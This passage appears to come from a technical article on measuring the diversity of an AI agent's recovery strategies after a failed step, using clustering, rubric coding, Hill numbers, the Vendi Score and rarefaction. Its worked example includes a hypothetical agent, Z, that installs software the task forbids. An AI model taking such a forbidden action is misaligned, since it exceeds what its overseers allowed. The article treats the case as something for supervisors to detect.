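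Agents also combine strategies. Suppose an agent exports the report to HTML, as in strategy B, then opens the page in the word processor and saves it as a PDF, as in strategy D. The missing engine prevents only the PDF step, and the word processor gets around that, so the attempt belongs with D, although sorting by the first step would put it with B. A script that tries the browser and calls the Python library if the browser fails contains two attempts in one command, either of which could succeed alone. The analyst should separate them before grouping.

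### Clustering by a distance threshold

Clustering automatically groups attempts by distance. The analyst chooses a threshold, and attempts closer to each other than that threshold go in the same group. With three or more attempts, this rule can be interpreted in several ways.

Suppose attempt P uses the converter to produce a PDF of the report directly. Attempt Q exports the report to HTML and then uses the converter to turn that into a PDF. Attempt R exports the report to HTML and prints it from a browser. Under some distance measure, P and Q are 0.3 apart, Q and R are 0.3 apart, and P and R are 0.6 apart. The threshold is 0.4.

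Single linkage joins two groups if at least one member of one is within the threshold of a member of the other. P, Q and R form one group because P and R are each within the threshold of Q. Complete linkage joins two groups only if every member of one is within the threshold of every member of the other. P and Q can still join, but R stays in its own group because it is 0.6 from P.

Complete linkage gives the better count here, because P and Q both need the missing engine and R doesn't. But Q is equally close to P and R, so depending on how the software breaks ties, it might join Q and R first and leave P alone. The count would still be two, but the groups would be wrong.

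Single linkage is prone to chaining, in which a series of small changes connects attempts that have little in common. If an agent changed one step at a time until it reached an entirely different route, all its attempts would count as one strategy. Complete linkage prevents this, but it can split a long series of near-repeats when the first and last differ by more than the threshold.

The same choice arises when a judge labels each pair "same" or "different". *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) studies how similar a model's answers to one prompt are by linking each pair that the judge calls the same, then counting the connected groups. This amounts to single linkage, so one mistaken "same" can merge two groups.

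Such mistakes add up quickly. Agent Y's six attempts belong to four groups (one retry, two of B, two of C and one of D), and 13 of the 15 possible pairs consist of attempts from different groups. If a judge wrongly called such a pair the same 5% of the time, independently for each pair, the probability of at least one false merger would be

$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 0.49$$

Mistakenly calling two attempts different does less harm to a large group. The judge would have to make at least five such mistakes to split X's six attempts into two groups. This way of counting therefore tends to understate the variety of a varied agent.

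A threshold cannot correct for a poor distance measure. Edit distance treats adding an installation step and switching from Firefox to Chrome as equally large changes, so any threshold either ignores both or counts both as new strategies, and is wrong about one of them. An analyst can choose the threshold using a separate set of pairs of attempts that readers have already sorted, and report how the number of groups changes as the threshold moves.

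### Behaviour spaces

An alternative is to choose the important features in advance and group attempts that match on all of them. *Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) develops this method for automated planning and argues against using distances between plans because a single number can't explain why two plans differ.

In their main example, rovers have to collect a soil sample, a rock sample and an image. The user cares about two features: the order in which the rovers collect these and the number of rovers in use. Together the features form a grid called a behaviour space. For each feature, the method needs a list of allowed values, a function that reads the value from a plan, and a rule that assigns it to one of the allowed values. Each plan then falls into one cell of the grid, which is its behaviour. For a set of plans $\Psi$ and features $v_1, \dots, v_n$,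 the behaviour count is the number of different cells that the plans occupy:

$$BC(\Psi) = \bigl|\{(v_1(\pi), \dots, v_n(\pi)) : \pi \in \Psi\}\bigr|$$

Abdelwahed and colleagues compare two sets of three plans on this count and on diversity scores that they calculate by adding up the distances between pairs of plans and normalising the total:

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Action distance | 0.81 | 0.55 |
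| State distance | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Uniqueness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour count | 2 | 3 |

Set A scores at least as high as set B on every distance measure, but two of its plans have the same sample order and the same number of rovers. The researchers conclude that B is more diverse. That is correct for a user who cares about those two features, but someone who cares about how far the rovers travel might still prefer A. So high distances between plans don't guarantee variety in the features a user cares about.

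The behaviour space can also guide the search for plans. The planner finds a plan, identifies the cell it falls in, excludes every plan in that cell and searches again. It stops when no remaining cell contains a valid plan or when it runs out of resources. An ordinary planner that excludes only the plans it has already found can return many versions of the same idea. Like the earlier planning work, this method deals with first ideas rather than attempts after failure.

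The method can be applied to a log if the analyst can read the features from it. For report.pdf, one feature could be the software that should write the PDF (the converter's engine, the browser, the library or the word processor), and another could be whether the attempt installs anything. X's six attempts all fall into the cell "engine, no installation", while Y's attempts occupy four cells. Strategy A would have its own cell, "engine, installation". Without the second feature, A would share a cell with X's retries, which would be a merging error.

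Adding features can only raise the behaviour count or leave it unchanged. If the analyst added page size, X's fifth attempt would move to a new cell and X would have two behaviours. A long list of features can therefore make any agent look more varied. The other weakness is that the analyst has to know the features beforehand. If an agent uploaded the report to an online conversion service, that attempt would go in a cell for "other software", along with every other idea the analyst hadn't foreseen.

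### Coding with a rubric

People and language models can also sort attempts by reading them, which researchers call coding. A coder who gets only the instruction to "mark new strategies" will probably rely on surface features such as the name of the program. A better rubric asks about the assumption behind each attempt:

1. Which step should deliver what the failed attempt did not?
2. What has to be true for that step to work?
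3. Would the earlier obstacle also stop this step?
4. Does any other attempt rely on the same condition at this step? If so, give both the same label.

Coders should write down the answer to the second question before choosing a label. For X's sixth attempt, which calls the converter from a script, the answer is "the converter can find a PDF engine", so it gets the same label as the original failure. For Y's third attempt, the answer is "the Python library can write a PDF by itself", so it gets a new label. The third question is about the environment, not the agent's beliefs, so trying a new page size is still a retry even if the agent expects it to solve the problem. Coders also need a "can't tell" option, because some logs don't contain enough information.

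Coders who know which agent made an attempt may find the variety they expect. The analyst can blind them by removing the agents' names, mixing the attempts of all agents in random order and hiding whether each run succeeded. Success is difficult to hide because the log reveals it, but the commands are often enough to identify the strategy, so the excerpt can stop just before the result of the last step. Removing the agent's own announcements of a new approach also helps, because they are unreliable.

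Two or more coders should then label the same attempts independently. The simplest statistic is the share of cases in which they agree, but coders who nearly always use the same label will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders compare 100 pairs of attempts, each calls 90 of them different, and they give the same label to 90 pairs. The agreement expected by chance is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so kappa is $0.08/0.18 \approx 0.44$. If each coder had called half the pairs different, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. The correction matters most for a varied agent such as Y, because nearly all pairs of its attempts are different.

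Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to any number of coders. In the study by Jain and colleagues, two groups of 11 people judged whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. Within each group, agreement was about 90% but alpha was 0.67.

Coders can agree closely and still group attempts wrongly. If two coders both grouped attempts by the program's name, they would agree on almost everything, and both would put the HTML export in the same group as the failed conversion.

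A language-model judge needs the same checks, plus a comparison with human coders on the kind of log it will label. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, compared a model's labels with their main human coder's on 50 sentences describing agents' behaviour. Kappa was 0.74 for broad categories and 0.71 for narrower ones. They also built a tool that labels whole trajectories, and refined it until its kappa with human coders exceeded 0.81 on trajectories they had set aside. Since they used that result to decide when to stop refining, agreement on new trajectories may be lower. Their categories describe types of activity, such as planning or retrieving information, so none of these kappas measures how well a model can distinguish the strategies an agent tries after a failure.

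### Recovery strategies in Agent-Diff

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo and colleagues gave nine models 224 office tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, which the agents operated by writing shell commands. From a qualitative reading of the logs, they derived 13 strategies for recovering from errors, plus an "other" category. The strategies include repeating the exact same action ("retry_same"), retrying with changed parameters, switching to another tool, looking up the correct value and abandoning the approach for a different one ("change_strategy").

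They then drew one run at random for each combination of model, task and documentation condition (with or without a description of the service's interface), for a total of 4,032. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked each strategy as present or absent in each run and quoted a passage as evidence. It identified at least one recovery strategy in 3,625 runs. The table gives the percentage of these runs in which it found each of three strategies, for all nine models together and for four of them individually.

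| Model | Same action again | Changed parameters | Change of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 12.1 | 49.8 | 40.8 |
| llama-4-scout | 40.8 | 75.9 | 65.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18.3 | 56.9 | 36.0 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 2.8 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| grok-4.1-fast | 2.7 | 51.9 | 36.7 |

Exact repeats were uncommon in most models, but 40.8% of llama-4-scout's runs contained at least one. A run can have several labels, and llama-4-scout had the highest rate in all three columns. It made more errors of every kind than the other models, so it had more chances both to repeat itself and to change course.

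The labels describe types of response, so they can't show how many mechanisms an agent tried. An agent that switched from the converter to the browser, then the library, then the word processor would get "change_strategy" once. "Changed parameters" would cover both a pointless new page size and the `-L` option that makes a download work. These categories may be adequate for comparing styles of recovery, but using them to count strategies produces both merging and splitting errors.

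Some labels may not reflect recovery. The judge found "lookup_correct_value" in 79.8% of the 3,625 runs, but 147 of the 224 tasks required the agent to find identifiers that the instructions didn't give. An agent would have to look these up even if nothing had gone wrong.

The judge also saw the run's score, along with one of the best runs on the same task and that run's score. This matters because one of the paper's main findings is that exact repetition goes with poor results. In eight of the nine models, runs with "retry_same" scored 11 to 36 points lower than the model's other runs, while gpt-oss-120b showed no clear difference. Seeing a low score may make the judge more likely to label a run as futile repetition, and the paper reports no comparison of these labels with human coding. Pysklo and colleagues acknowledge that task difficulty could also explain the finding. Runs with a change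 of strategy also scored lower in eight of the nine models, though usually by less. This would be expected if hard tasks led to more recovery attempts of every kind.

### Differences that matter for the task

Which differences count also depends on what the task is for. Jain and colleagues divide prompts into eight types and give the judge a separate test of sameness for each. For a factual question with one correct answer, only a different answer counts. For a maths problem, a different method counts even if the answer is the same. For a poem, a change of genre, tone or structure counts, but new wording alone does not.

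One of their examples is the equation $2^8 = 4^x$. One response writes 4 as $2^2$ and compares the exponents, while another takes logarithms of both sides. Both get $x = 4$, so the two responses count as the same if compared by answer but as different if compared by method.

To check their approach, the researchers asked 11 people to compare 105 pairs of answers without giving them task-specific definitions. Three language-model judges given the definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for a distance based on shared words. These are good results for the task-specific tests, but there were only 15 pairs for each type of task. The researchers also left out the maths problems because several annotators didn't know enough maths to judge them. Those problems are the most relevant here, since using different methods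 to reach one answer is the closest match to trying different routes to one goal.

The study kept practical problems, such as how to tighten a loose door knob without the right screwdriver. Answers to that prompt include gripping the screw with pliers and wrapping a rubber band around the base. On problems of this type, the judges' correlations with people ranged from 0.83 to 1.00, compared with 0.66 for embeddings and 0.46 for shared words. The answers were written proposals that nobody carried out, so they are evidence about first ideas.

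In the same study, models asked for different responses without a task-specific definition of "different" gave about two different answers on average to questions with only one correct answer. For maths problems, the same request produced no real variety of method, whereas asking explicitly for different strategies produced two or three strategies among five responses.

Agent tasks vary in the same way. X's six calls are retries because the goal is to produce a PDF. If the goal were to find which options trigger a bug in the converter, changing one option at a time would be a sensible way to test them, and the analyst should count the same commands as six attempts with different purposes.

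### Choosing the level of detail

Even when the task and the obstacle are fixed, attempts can be grouped at several levels, and the best level depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to stop an agent from wasting money may need to know only whether an attempt repeats the blocked approach. Someone who wants to know whether the agent could manage without a browser has to put the browser, the library and the word processor in separate groups. A supervisor who has forbidden installation needs strategy A in its own group, even if it rarely occurs.

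Gao and colleagues describe agent behaviour at three levels, with 10, 46 and 120 categories. They compare a successful and a failed run by the same coding agent. At the broadest level, reasoning and executing dominate both runs. The finest labels show that in the failed run, the agent recognised it should test its changes, concluded it couldn't, and submitted them anyway. But finer categories are harder to apply consistently. Kappa between two human coders was 0.87 with 10 categories and 0.72 with 46, even after rounds of discussion and changes to the definitions.

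The level of grouping can also reverse which of two agents appears more diverse. Suppose one agent prints the report from four different browsers, while another prints it from one browser and also uses a Python library. Grouping by program gives the first agent four strategies and the second two, but grouping by mechanism gives the first agent one and the second two. Reporting only one level would be misleading, since readers couldn't tell that the other gives the opposite ranking.

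Analysts should therefore report results at two or more nested levels, with each fine group entirely within one coarse group. If two agents rank the same way at every level, the conclusion doesn't depend on how finely the analyst grouped the attempts. If the ranking changes, the analyst has to explain which level fits the question.

For the report.pdf task, the coarse level can record whether the attempt repeats the blocked conversion, removes the obstacle or goes around it. The fine level records the mechanism.

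| Coarse group | Fine group | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the blocked conversion | Converter without an engine | 6 | 1 |
| Remove the obstacle | A: install the engine | 0 | 0 |
| Go around the obstacle | B: export to HTML and print from a browser | 0 | 2 |
| Go around the obstacle | C: write the PDF with a Python library | 0 | 2 |
| Go around the obstacle | D: save as PDF from a word processor | 0 | 1 |

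Y's attempts are more varied than X's at both levels, since Y has two coarse groups and four fine ones, while X has only one of each. Grouping by exact command would hide this difference because X used a different command in each of its six continuations, so Y could at most match it.

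## Scores for the diversity of a set of attempts

A diversity score reduces a set of attempts to a single number, after an analyst has sorted the attempts into strategies or measured the distances between them. Some scores use only the number of attempts in each strategy, and others use the distances. Researchers developed nearly all of these scores for animal species, images, molecules or text, so published tests give little evidence of how well they work on an agent's attempts after a failure. The calculations below for agents X and Y are illustrations.

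### Scores from counts

Across its six continuations, Agent Y retried the converter once, used the browser (B) twice, the Python library (C) twice and the word processor (D) once. The simplest score is the number of different strategies, which is 4 for Y and 1 for X. This score doesn't depend on how often each strategy occurs, so an agent that called the broken converter 97 times and tried B, C and D once each would also score 4.

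Shannon entropy takes frequency into account. If $p_i$ is the share of attempts that belong to strategy $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Shannon entropy is the uncertainty, in bits, about which strategy a randomly chosen attempt uses. Y's attempts are split among four strategies in shares of 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, so its entropy is 1.92 bits. X's attempts all use the same strategy, so its entropy is 0.

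A score of $H$ bits is easier to interpret when converted to an effective number, $2^H$, which is how many equally common, completely distinct strategies would give the same score. For Y this is $2^{1.92} \approx 3.78$, slightly below 4 because Y uses two of its four strategies less often than the others.

The Simpson index is the probability that two random draws from the set, with replacement, give the same strategy:

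$$\sum_i p_i^2 = \frac{1 + 4 + 4 + 1}{36} \approx 0.28$$

Its inverse is also an effective number, which is 3.6 for Y. This is lower than the Shannon figure because squaring the shares gives common strategies more weight.

All three effective numbers belong to one family, the Hill numbers, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, define the Hill number of order $q$ in a form equivalent to

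$$D_q = \Bigl(\sum_i p_i^q\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order sets how much weight common strategies get relative to rare ones. At order 0, every strategy counts equally, however rare. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is the Shannon effective number. Order 2 gives the inverse Simpson index, and as the order approaches infinity, the score depends only on the most common strategy.

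| Agent | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: six retries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y: 1, 2, 2, 1 | 4 | 3.78 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 97 retries, then B, C and D once each | 4 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

A supervisor checking whether an agent ever installs forbidden software should use a low order, since one installation in a hundred attempts barely changes the score at higher orders. An engineer looking for wasteful repetition should use a high order. Pasarkar and Dieng make a similar recommendation for image generators, with orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

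Effective numbers also make comparisons easier. Suppose one agent uses four strategies equally often and another uses eight equally often. Entropy rises from 2 bits to 3, and the probability that two draws differ rises from 0.75 to 0.875, but the effective number doubles from 4 to 8. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, prefer effective numbers partly because their ratios and percentages are easy to interpret.

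### Disagreement in a small sample

One minus the Simpson index is the probability that two draws give different strategies. For Y it is 0.72, which is too low as an estimate of how often two new continuations would differ. The reason is that drawing with replacement can pick the same attempt twice, and in a set of six this happens one time in six. An estimator that compares only different attempts removes the problem. If $n_u$ of the $n$ attempts use strategy $u$,

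$$\hat{D} = 1 - \frac{\sum_u n_u(n_u - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For Y this is $1 - 4/30 \approx 0.87$, which is also the share of its 15 pairs of attempts in which the strategies differ. For X it is 0. If the attempts are independent, the estimator is correct on average for any sample of two or more attempts.

Converting this figure into an effective number as well gives unreliable results in small samples. For Y, the effective number would be $1/(1 - 0.87)$, or 7.5 using the unrounded figure, although Y made only six attempts. If all six had used different strategies, the result would be infinite.

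*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the estimator to a small language-model agent that carries out simulated household tasks. The researchers took 64 states from the agent's runs, sampled 32 new responses at each, and grouped responses that produced the same executed action. At 41 of the 64 states, all 32 responses produced the same action. Disagreement averaged 0.18 at states where the agent's model had given the original response a relatively low probability, and 0.10 at the states paired with them.

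Those states came from ordinary runs, not from points just after a failure, and the groups were single actions, not strategies. The procedure would still apply directly to continuations. It also avoids one kind of splitting error, since two responses with different reasoning count as the same if they lead to the same action.

### Mean pairwise distance and the determinant

Scores based on counts treat any two strategies as equally different. In the report.pdf task, an analyst might consider the browser and the word processor more alike than the browser and the Python library, because the first two both open and save the document in a desktop program. Scores based on distances between strategies can reflect this.

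The most common of them is mean pairwise distance, the average distance over all pairs of attempts:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

If attempts with the same strategy are at distance 0 and all others are at distance 1, the average distance for Y is 13/15, or 0.87, which equals its disagreement. If B and D are only 0.5 apart, the average falls to 0.80.

The determinant score is the determinant of a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each attempt. Each entry is the similarity between two attempts, which here is 1 minus their distance. Geometrically, each attempt is an arrow of length 1, similar attempts point in similar directions, and the determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span. With one attempt from each of Y's four strategies, the score is 1 if the strategies are wholly dissimilar and 0.75 if B and D have a similarity of 0.5.

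With all six of Y's attempts, however, the determinant is 0. Two identical arrows span no volume, so any duplicate makes the score 0, as Friedman and Dieng point out. X also scores 0, so the determinant can't distinguish an agent that repeats one strategy once from an agent that uses the same strategy every time.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng's own measure, the Vendi Score, extends the Shannon effective number to strategies that partly resemble each other. It also starts from the similarity matrix $K$ of the $n$ attempts. The analyst divides every entry by $n$, calculates the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of the result, and treats them as if they were shares:

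$$VS = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

Eigenvalues measure how much of the set lies along each of several independent directions. They add up to 1 because every attempt has a similarity of 1 to itself. If the strategies are completely dissimilar, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the strategies' shares of the attempts. Y's are then 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, and its Vendi Score is 3.78, the same as the Shannon figure. Pasarkar and Dieng prove that this match holds for every order, so each Hill number has a corresponding Vendi Score.

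If B and D instead have a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues for the converter and the library stay the same. The other two become more uneven, changing from 0.333 and 0.167 to 0.394 and 0.106, so the score falls to 3.56. If B and D were identical, the score would fall to 2.75, the value for three strategies with shares of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The analyst therefore has to choose a number for the similarity of B and D, rather than decide whether they are one strategy or two.

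The Vendi Score can also distinguish between sets that have the same mean pairwise distance. Suppose an agent can fetch a file from the original server or a mirror, using a command-line program or a browser. Two attempts have a similarity of 1 if they share both the source and the program, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. One agent makes two attempts using the command line with the original server and two using the browser with the mirror. Another tries each of the four combinations once. Mean pairwise distance is 0.67 for both agents, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second. Friedman and Dieng demonstrate the same effect with shapes and colours.

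The similarity function must never produce a matrix with a negative eigenvalue. Similarities from text embeddings usually meet this condition because they are calculated as products of vectors. One minus a normalised edit distance isn't guaranteed to meet it, so an analyst who uses that measure should check the eigenvalues first.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies the score to answers written with a known number of intended strategies. The researchers used answers to 7,112 questions written under 65 problem-solving heuristics, such as using an analogy or solving an auxiliary problem, and calculated the score for each question from embeddings of its answers. The score rose as they added heuristics but stayed below the number of heuristics, which they attribute to overlap between strategies. Answers to the same question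 also share a subject, which makes their embeddings more similar whatever method they use, so the score should not be read as a literal count of strategies. The result supports using the score to compare sets of first ideas only, because the answers were training data and did not follow a failed attempt.

### Routes through ordered states

The Vendi Score does not depend on the order in which the attempts are listed, which suits a set of continuations. The similarity function determines whether the score reflects the order of steps within an attempt. If the function compares only which states two runs visited, it treats a clockwise walk round a ring of rooms as identical to an anticlockwise walk from the same room.

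*Beyond Reward Maximization* introduces the Temporal Vendi Score, which is meant to fix this for reinforcement-learning agents (agents that learn by trial and error from a reward). Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, lists the work as a conference poster from March 2026. The score is still an entropy of eigenvalues, but the similarity between two runs reflects the order in which they visit states and how the environment changes over time.

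The researchers tested the score in simple environments where they controlled how many different ways there were to solve the problem, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. They report that the score ranked diversity more reliably than standard alternatives, and that it also works in a larger environment with continuous states. They compared agents' sampled runs, not attempts after a failure.

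When state distance accounts for order, it still can't distinguish between failed commands that change nothing. For a terminal agent, the analyst would have to include the actions as well.

### Three axioms

With so many scores available, one way to choose is to state what any good score should do and check which ones comply. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity*, propose three axioms for sets of a fixed size:

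- **Monotonicity:** if one or more distances increase and none decreases, the score increases.
- **Uniqueness:** a set with a duplicate scores lower than the same set with the duplicate replaced by an item that differs from all the others.
- **Continuity:** a tiny change in the distances never makes the score jump.

Mean pairwise distance satisfies monotonicity and continuity but fails uniqueness, because replacing a duplicate with a new point can lower the average. Four points on a line at 0, 0, 1 and 1 have an average distance of 0.67, since four of the six pairs are at distance 1 and two are at distance 0. Replacing one duplicate, to give 0, 1/3, 1 and 1, lowers the average to 0.61, and spacing the points evenly, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, lowers it to 0.56. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give a larger example with 16 points in a square, which average 0.91 when they are piled up at the four corners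 and 0.71 when they are spread out.

Under mean pairwise distance, an agent that alternates between two extremes can score higher than one that also tries the options in between. This can't happen if every distance is 0 or 1, because replacing a duplicate with a new strategy then always raises the average. It can happen with graded distances, which are the usual reason for choosing this score.

The Vendi Score fails monotonicity as well as uniqueness. In the earlier example, the attempts P (convert directly), Q (export to HTML, then use the converter) and R (export to HTML, then print from a browser) have a Vendi Score of 2.06, with distances of 0.3 between P and Q, 0.3 between Q and R, and 0.6 between P and R. If a different distance measure put P and R at the maximum distance of 1 and left the other distances unchanged, the score would fall to 1.93, even though the attempts would be further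 apart. Under that measure, Q is very similar to two attempts that have nothing in common, so mathematically it is almost a blend of them and adds little to the score.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova checked 14 existing measures, and none satisfies all three axioms. The table gives their results for five of these and for two measures they constructed.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
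|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Determinant | No | No | Yes |
| Vendi Score | No | No | Yes |
| Rényi kernel entropy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of distinct items | No | Yes | No |
| MultiDimVolume | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IntegralMaxClique | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rényi kernel entropy is the logarithm of the order-2 Vendi Score, so using order 2 instead of order 1 restores monotonicity if no similarity is negative. For P, Q and R, the order-2 score rises from 1.70 to 1.81 when the distance between P and R increases.

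MultiDimVolume looks at every possible subset of the attempts. For each size $k$, it finds the subset whose pairwise distances have the largest product, and then adds up these products:

$$\sum_{k=2}^{n} \ \max_{|K|=k} \ \prod_{i<j \in K} d_{ij}$$

A subset that contains a duplicate has a product of 0, so duplicates add nothing. The four evenly spaced points score 1.24 and the piled-up points score 1, so the evenly spaced points correctly rank higher. If Y's strategies are completely dissimilar, Y scores 3 (one for each strategy after the first) and X scores 0.

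No efficient method is known for calculating MultiDimVolume on large sets. Mironov and Prokhorenkova therefore treat it mainly as proof that the axioms are compatible, though they note that such measures are still usable on small sets. The attempts an agent makes after a failure usually form a small set. Six attempts have 57 subsets of two or more, and twelve have 4,083, few enough for a computer to check almost instantly.

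A more serious limitation is that measures satisfying the axioms cannot depend on how often each strategy occurs. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that, for a fixed number of items, uniqueness and continuity together make the score the same whichever items are duplicated. If a duplicate of B is moved by a tiny amount, it is no longer a duplicate, so by uniqueness the set scores higher than it would with a duplicate of C in that place. By continuity, the tiny move hardly changed the score, so a set with a duplicate of B must score at least as high as one with a duplicate of C. The same argument works with B and C swapped, so the two scores must be equal.

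An agent whose six attempts divide 3, 1, 1, 1 must therefore get the same score as Y, whose attempts divide 2, 2, 1, 1. Mironov and Prokhorenkova find this reasonable because they use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably, and a duplicate covers nothing new. It is less reasonable for someone who wants to know how an agent tends to behave, because an agent that tries the broken converter half the time is more repetitive than Y. Its Shannon effective number is 3.46, compared with 3.78 for Y. Failing the uniqueness axiom is therefore a fault in a score meant to show which options an agent reached, but some such failure is unavoidable in a score meant to describe the agent's habits.

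### A benchmark of embedding-based scores

Axioms show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures that work on embeddings, including mean pairwise distance, a version of the determinant and the Vendi Score. They varied three components of diversity separately:

- **Variety:** the number of categories in the set.
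- **Balance:** how evenly the items are spread over the categories.
- **Disparity:** how different the categories are from one another.

The test for each component used sequences of five datasets in which only that component increased, and checked whether each measure put the five in the right order. One group of datasets contained simulated points, and the other contained Wikipedia sentences categorized by article topic. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering.

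On the simulated points, six measures reached an average correlation of at least 0.9 on all three components, with little variation between repetitions. None did so on real text. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and measures its structure, performed best on text, with an average correlation of 0.88. The Vendi Score averaged 0.77. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, averaged about half as much on text as on simulated points. Su and colleagues recommend against using it. They suggest Graph Entropy, or the Vendi Score as a second choice, when no single component is of special interest.

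The Vendi Score breaks two of the three axioms but still ordered most of the benchmark's realistic datasets correctly. The benchmark did not test the axioms themselves. Its results also depend on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance handled variety and balance poorly with the main model but reasonably well with another.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to attempts after a failure. Every dataset contained 10,000 items, whereas an analyst may have only six continuations. A sentence's topic is also much easier to detect in an embedding than the mechanism of a shell command. If readers have already sorted a small set of attempts into strategies, an analyst can compute Hill numbers without an embedding, then use a distance-based score to check whether the result depends on treating all strategies as equally different.

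### Different numbers of attempts

Most of these scores are directly comparable only between agents that made the same number of attempts. More attempts give an agent more chances to use a rare strategy. A Hill number or Vendi Score also can't exceed the number of attempts, so an agent that makes three attempts can score at most 3, even if all three are completely different.

Suppose agent Z continues twelve times from the saved state in the report.pdf task. It calls the broken converter five times, uses the browser three times, the Python library twice and the word processor once, and installs the missing engine once, although the task forbids it. Z tried five strategies and Y tried four, but Z made twice as many attempts.

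Rarefaction, a method from ecology, scales the larger sample down to the size of the smaller one. It asks how many strategies would appear, on average, in a random selection of $m$ of the $N$ attempts. If strategy $u$ occurs $N_u$ times, the expected number is

$$E[S_m] = \sum_u \left[1 - \binom{N - N_u}{m} \Big/ \binom{N}{m}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that the selection misses strategy $u$. For Z, $N$ is 12 and $m$ is 6, so there are 924 possible selections. The converter is missing from 7 of them, the browser from 84, the library from 210, and the word processor and the installation from 462 each. The probabilities of including the five strategies are therefore 0.99, 0.91, 0.77, 0.50 and 0.50, which add up to 3.67.

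| Score | Y, 6 attempts | Z, 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strategies | 4 | 5 |
| Shannon effective number | 3.78 | 4.15 |
| Inverse Simpson index | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Disagreement estimator | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Expected strategies in six attempts | 4 | 3.67 |

Z looks more varied on the first two rows and less varied on the last two. The disagreement estimator and mean pairwise distance don't need rarefaction, because their averages don't depend on the sample size. For the other scores, the analyst can draw many random sets of six from Z's attempts, score each set and average the results.

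The correction removes the apparent evidence that Z is more varied, but it doesn't establish that Y is. About 60% of the possible selections from Z contain four or more strategies, so Y's result would not be unusual for an agent that behaved like Z. The correction also doesn't account for strategies that neither agent has shown yet, which is a question of coverage.

Real runs differ enough in length for this to matter. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, failed runs were longer than successful ones for all three coding agents on both sets of tasks, by 12.6% to 82.5% on average. OpenHands had the largest gap, with an average of about 99 steps in failed runs and 54 in successful ones. Run length also differed between agents. On the same tasks, SWE-agent's successful runs averaged 152 steps.

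These are steps in whole runs, not attempts after a failure, so they don't show how many approaches each agent tried. But if attempts differed in the same proportion as steps do in the largest gap, a failed run would have about seven attempts for every four in a successful one. An agent that chose each attempt's strategy independently from Y's four, in Y's proportions, would use an average of 2.64 different strategies in four attempts and 3.32 in seven. Failed runs would then contain about a quarter more strategies even though the agent chose strategies the same way in both, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that trying more strategies leads to failure.

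Rarefaction suits continuations because their order doesn't matter. Successive attempts within one run are ordered, and a random selection would mix early attempts with later ones that depend on them. For these, the analyst can compare, for example, the first three attempts of each run and leave out runs with fewer. But this excludes runs in which the agent succeeded quickly, so the comparison covers only cases that the agent found difficult. If one agent solves many more tasks on its second try than another, their remaining runs may come from quite different tasks, so the analyst should compare the agents only on tasks where both made at least three attempts.

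## Novel attempts and repeated failures

Diversity scores describe a whole set of attempts, so they don't show whether an agent's latest attempt is new or repeats an approach that already failed. Novelty scores can show this, but the result depends on the reference set.

### Three reference sets

To study recovery, an analyst usually needs to compare each attempt with the agent's own earlier attempts in the same run. If the comparison includes only failed attempts, any attempt that reuses one of their strategies is a retry. Novelty resets with each run, so if an agent turns to the browser in every run, its first use of the browser counts as novel each time.

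An analyst can judge how unusual an approach is by comparing it with other agents' attempts at the same task. In the report.pdf task, agent Z's approach of installing the missing engine is novel relative to agents X and Y because neither tried it. It is also the one strategy the task forbids, so an unusual attempt isn't necessarily a good one. Novelty also depends on which agents the analyst includes, since installing the engine would probably look ordinary among a thousand agents.

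The remaining reference set is the training data, the text and other material the model learned from. An agent may use the browser route for the first time in a run even though its training data cont
ain many descriptions of that workaround. Outsiders usually can't inspect the data, so they can't tell whether an approach is absent from it.

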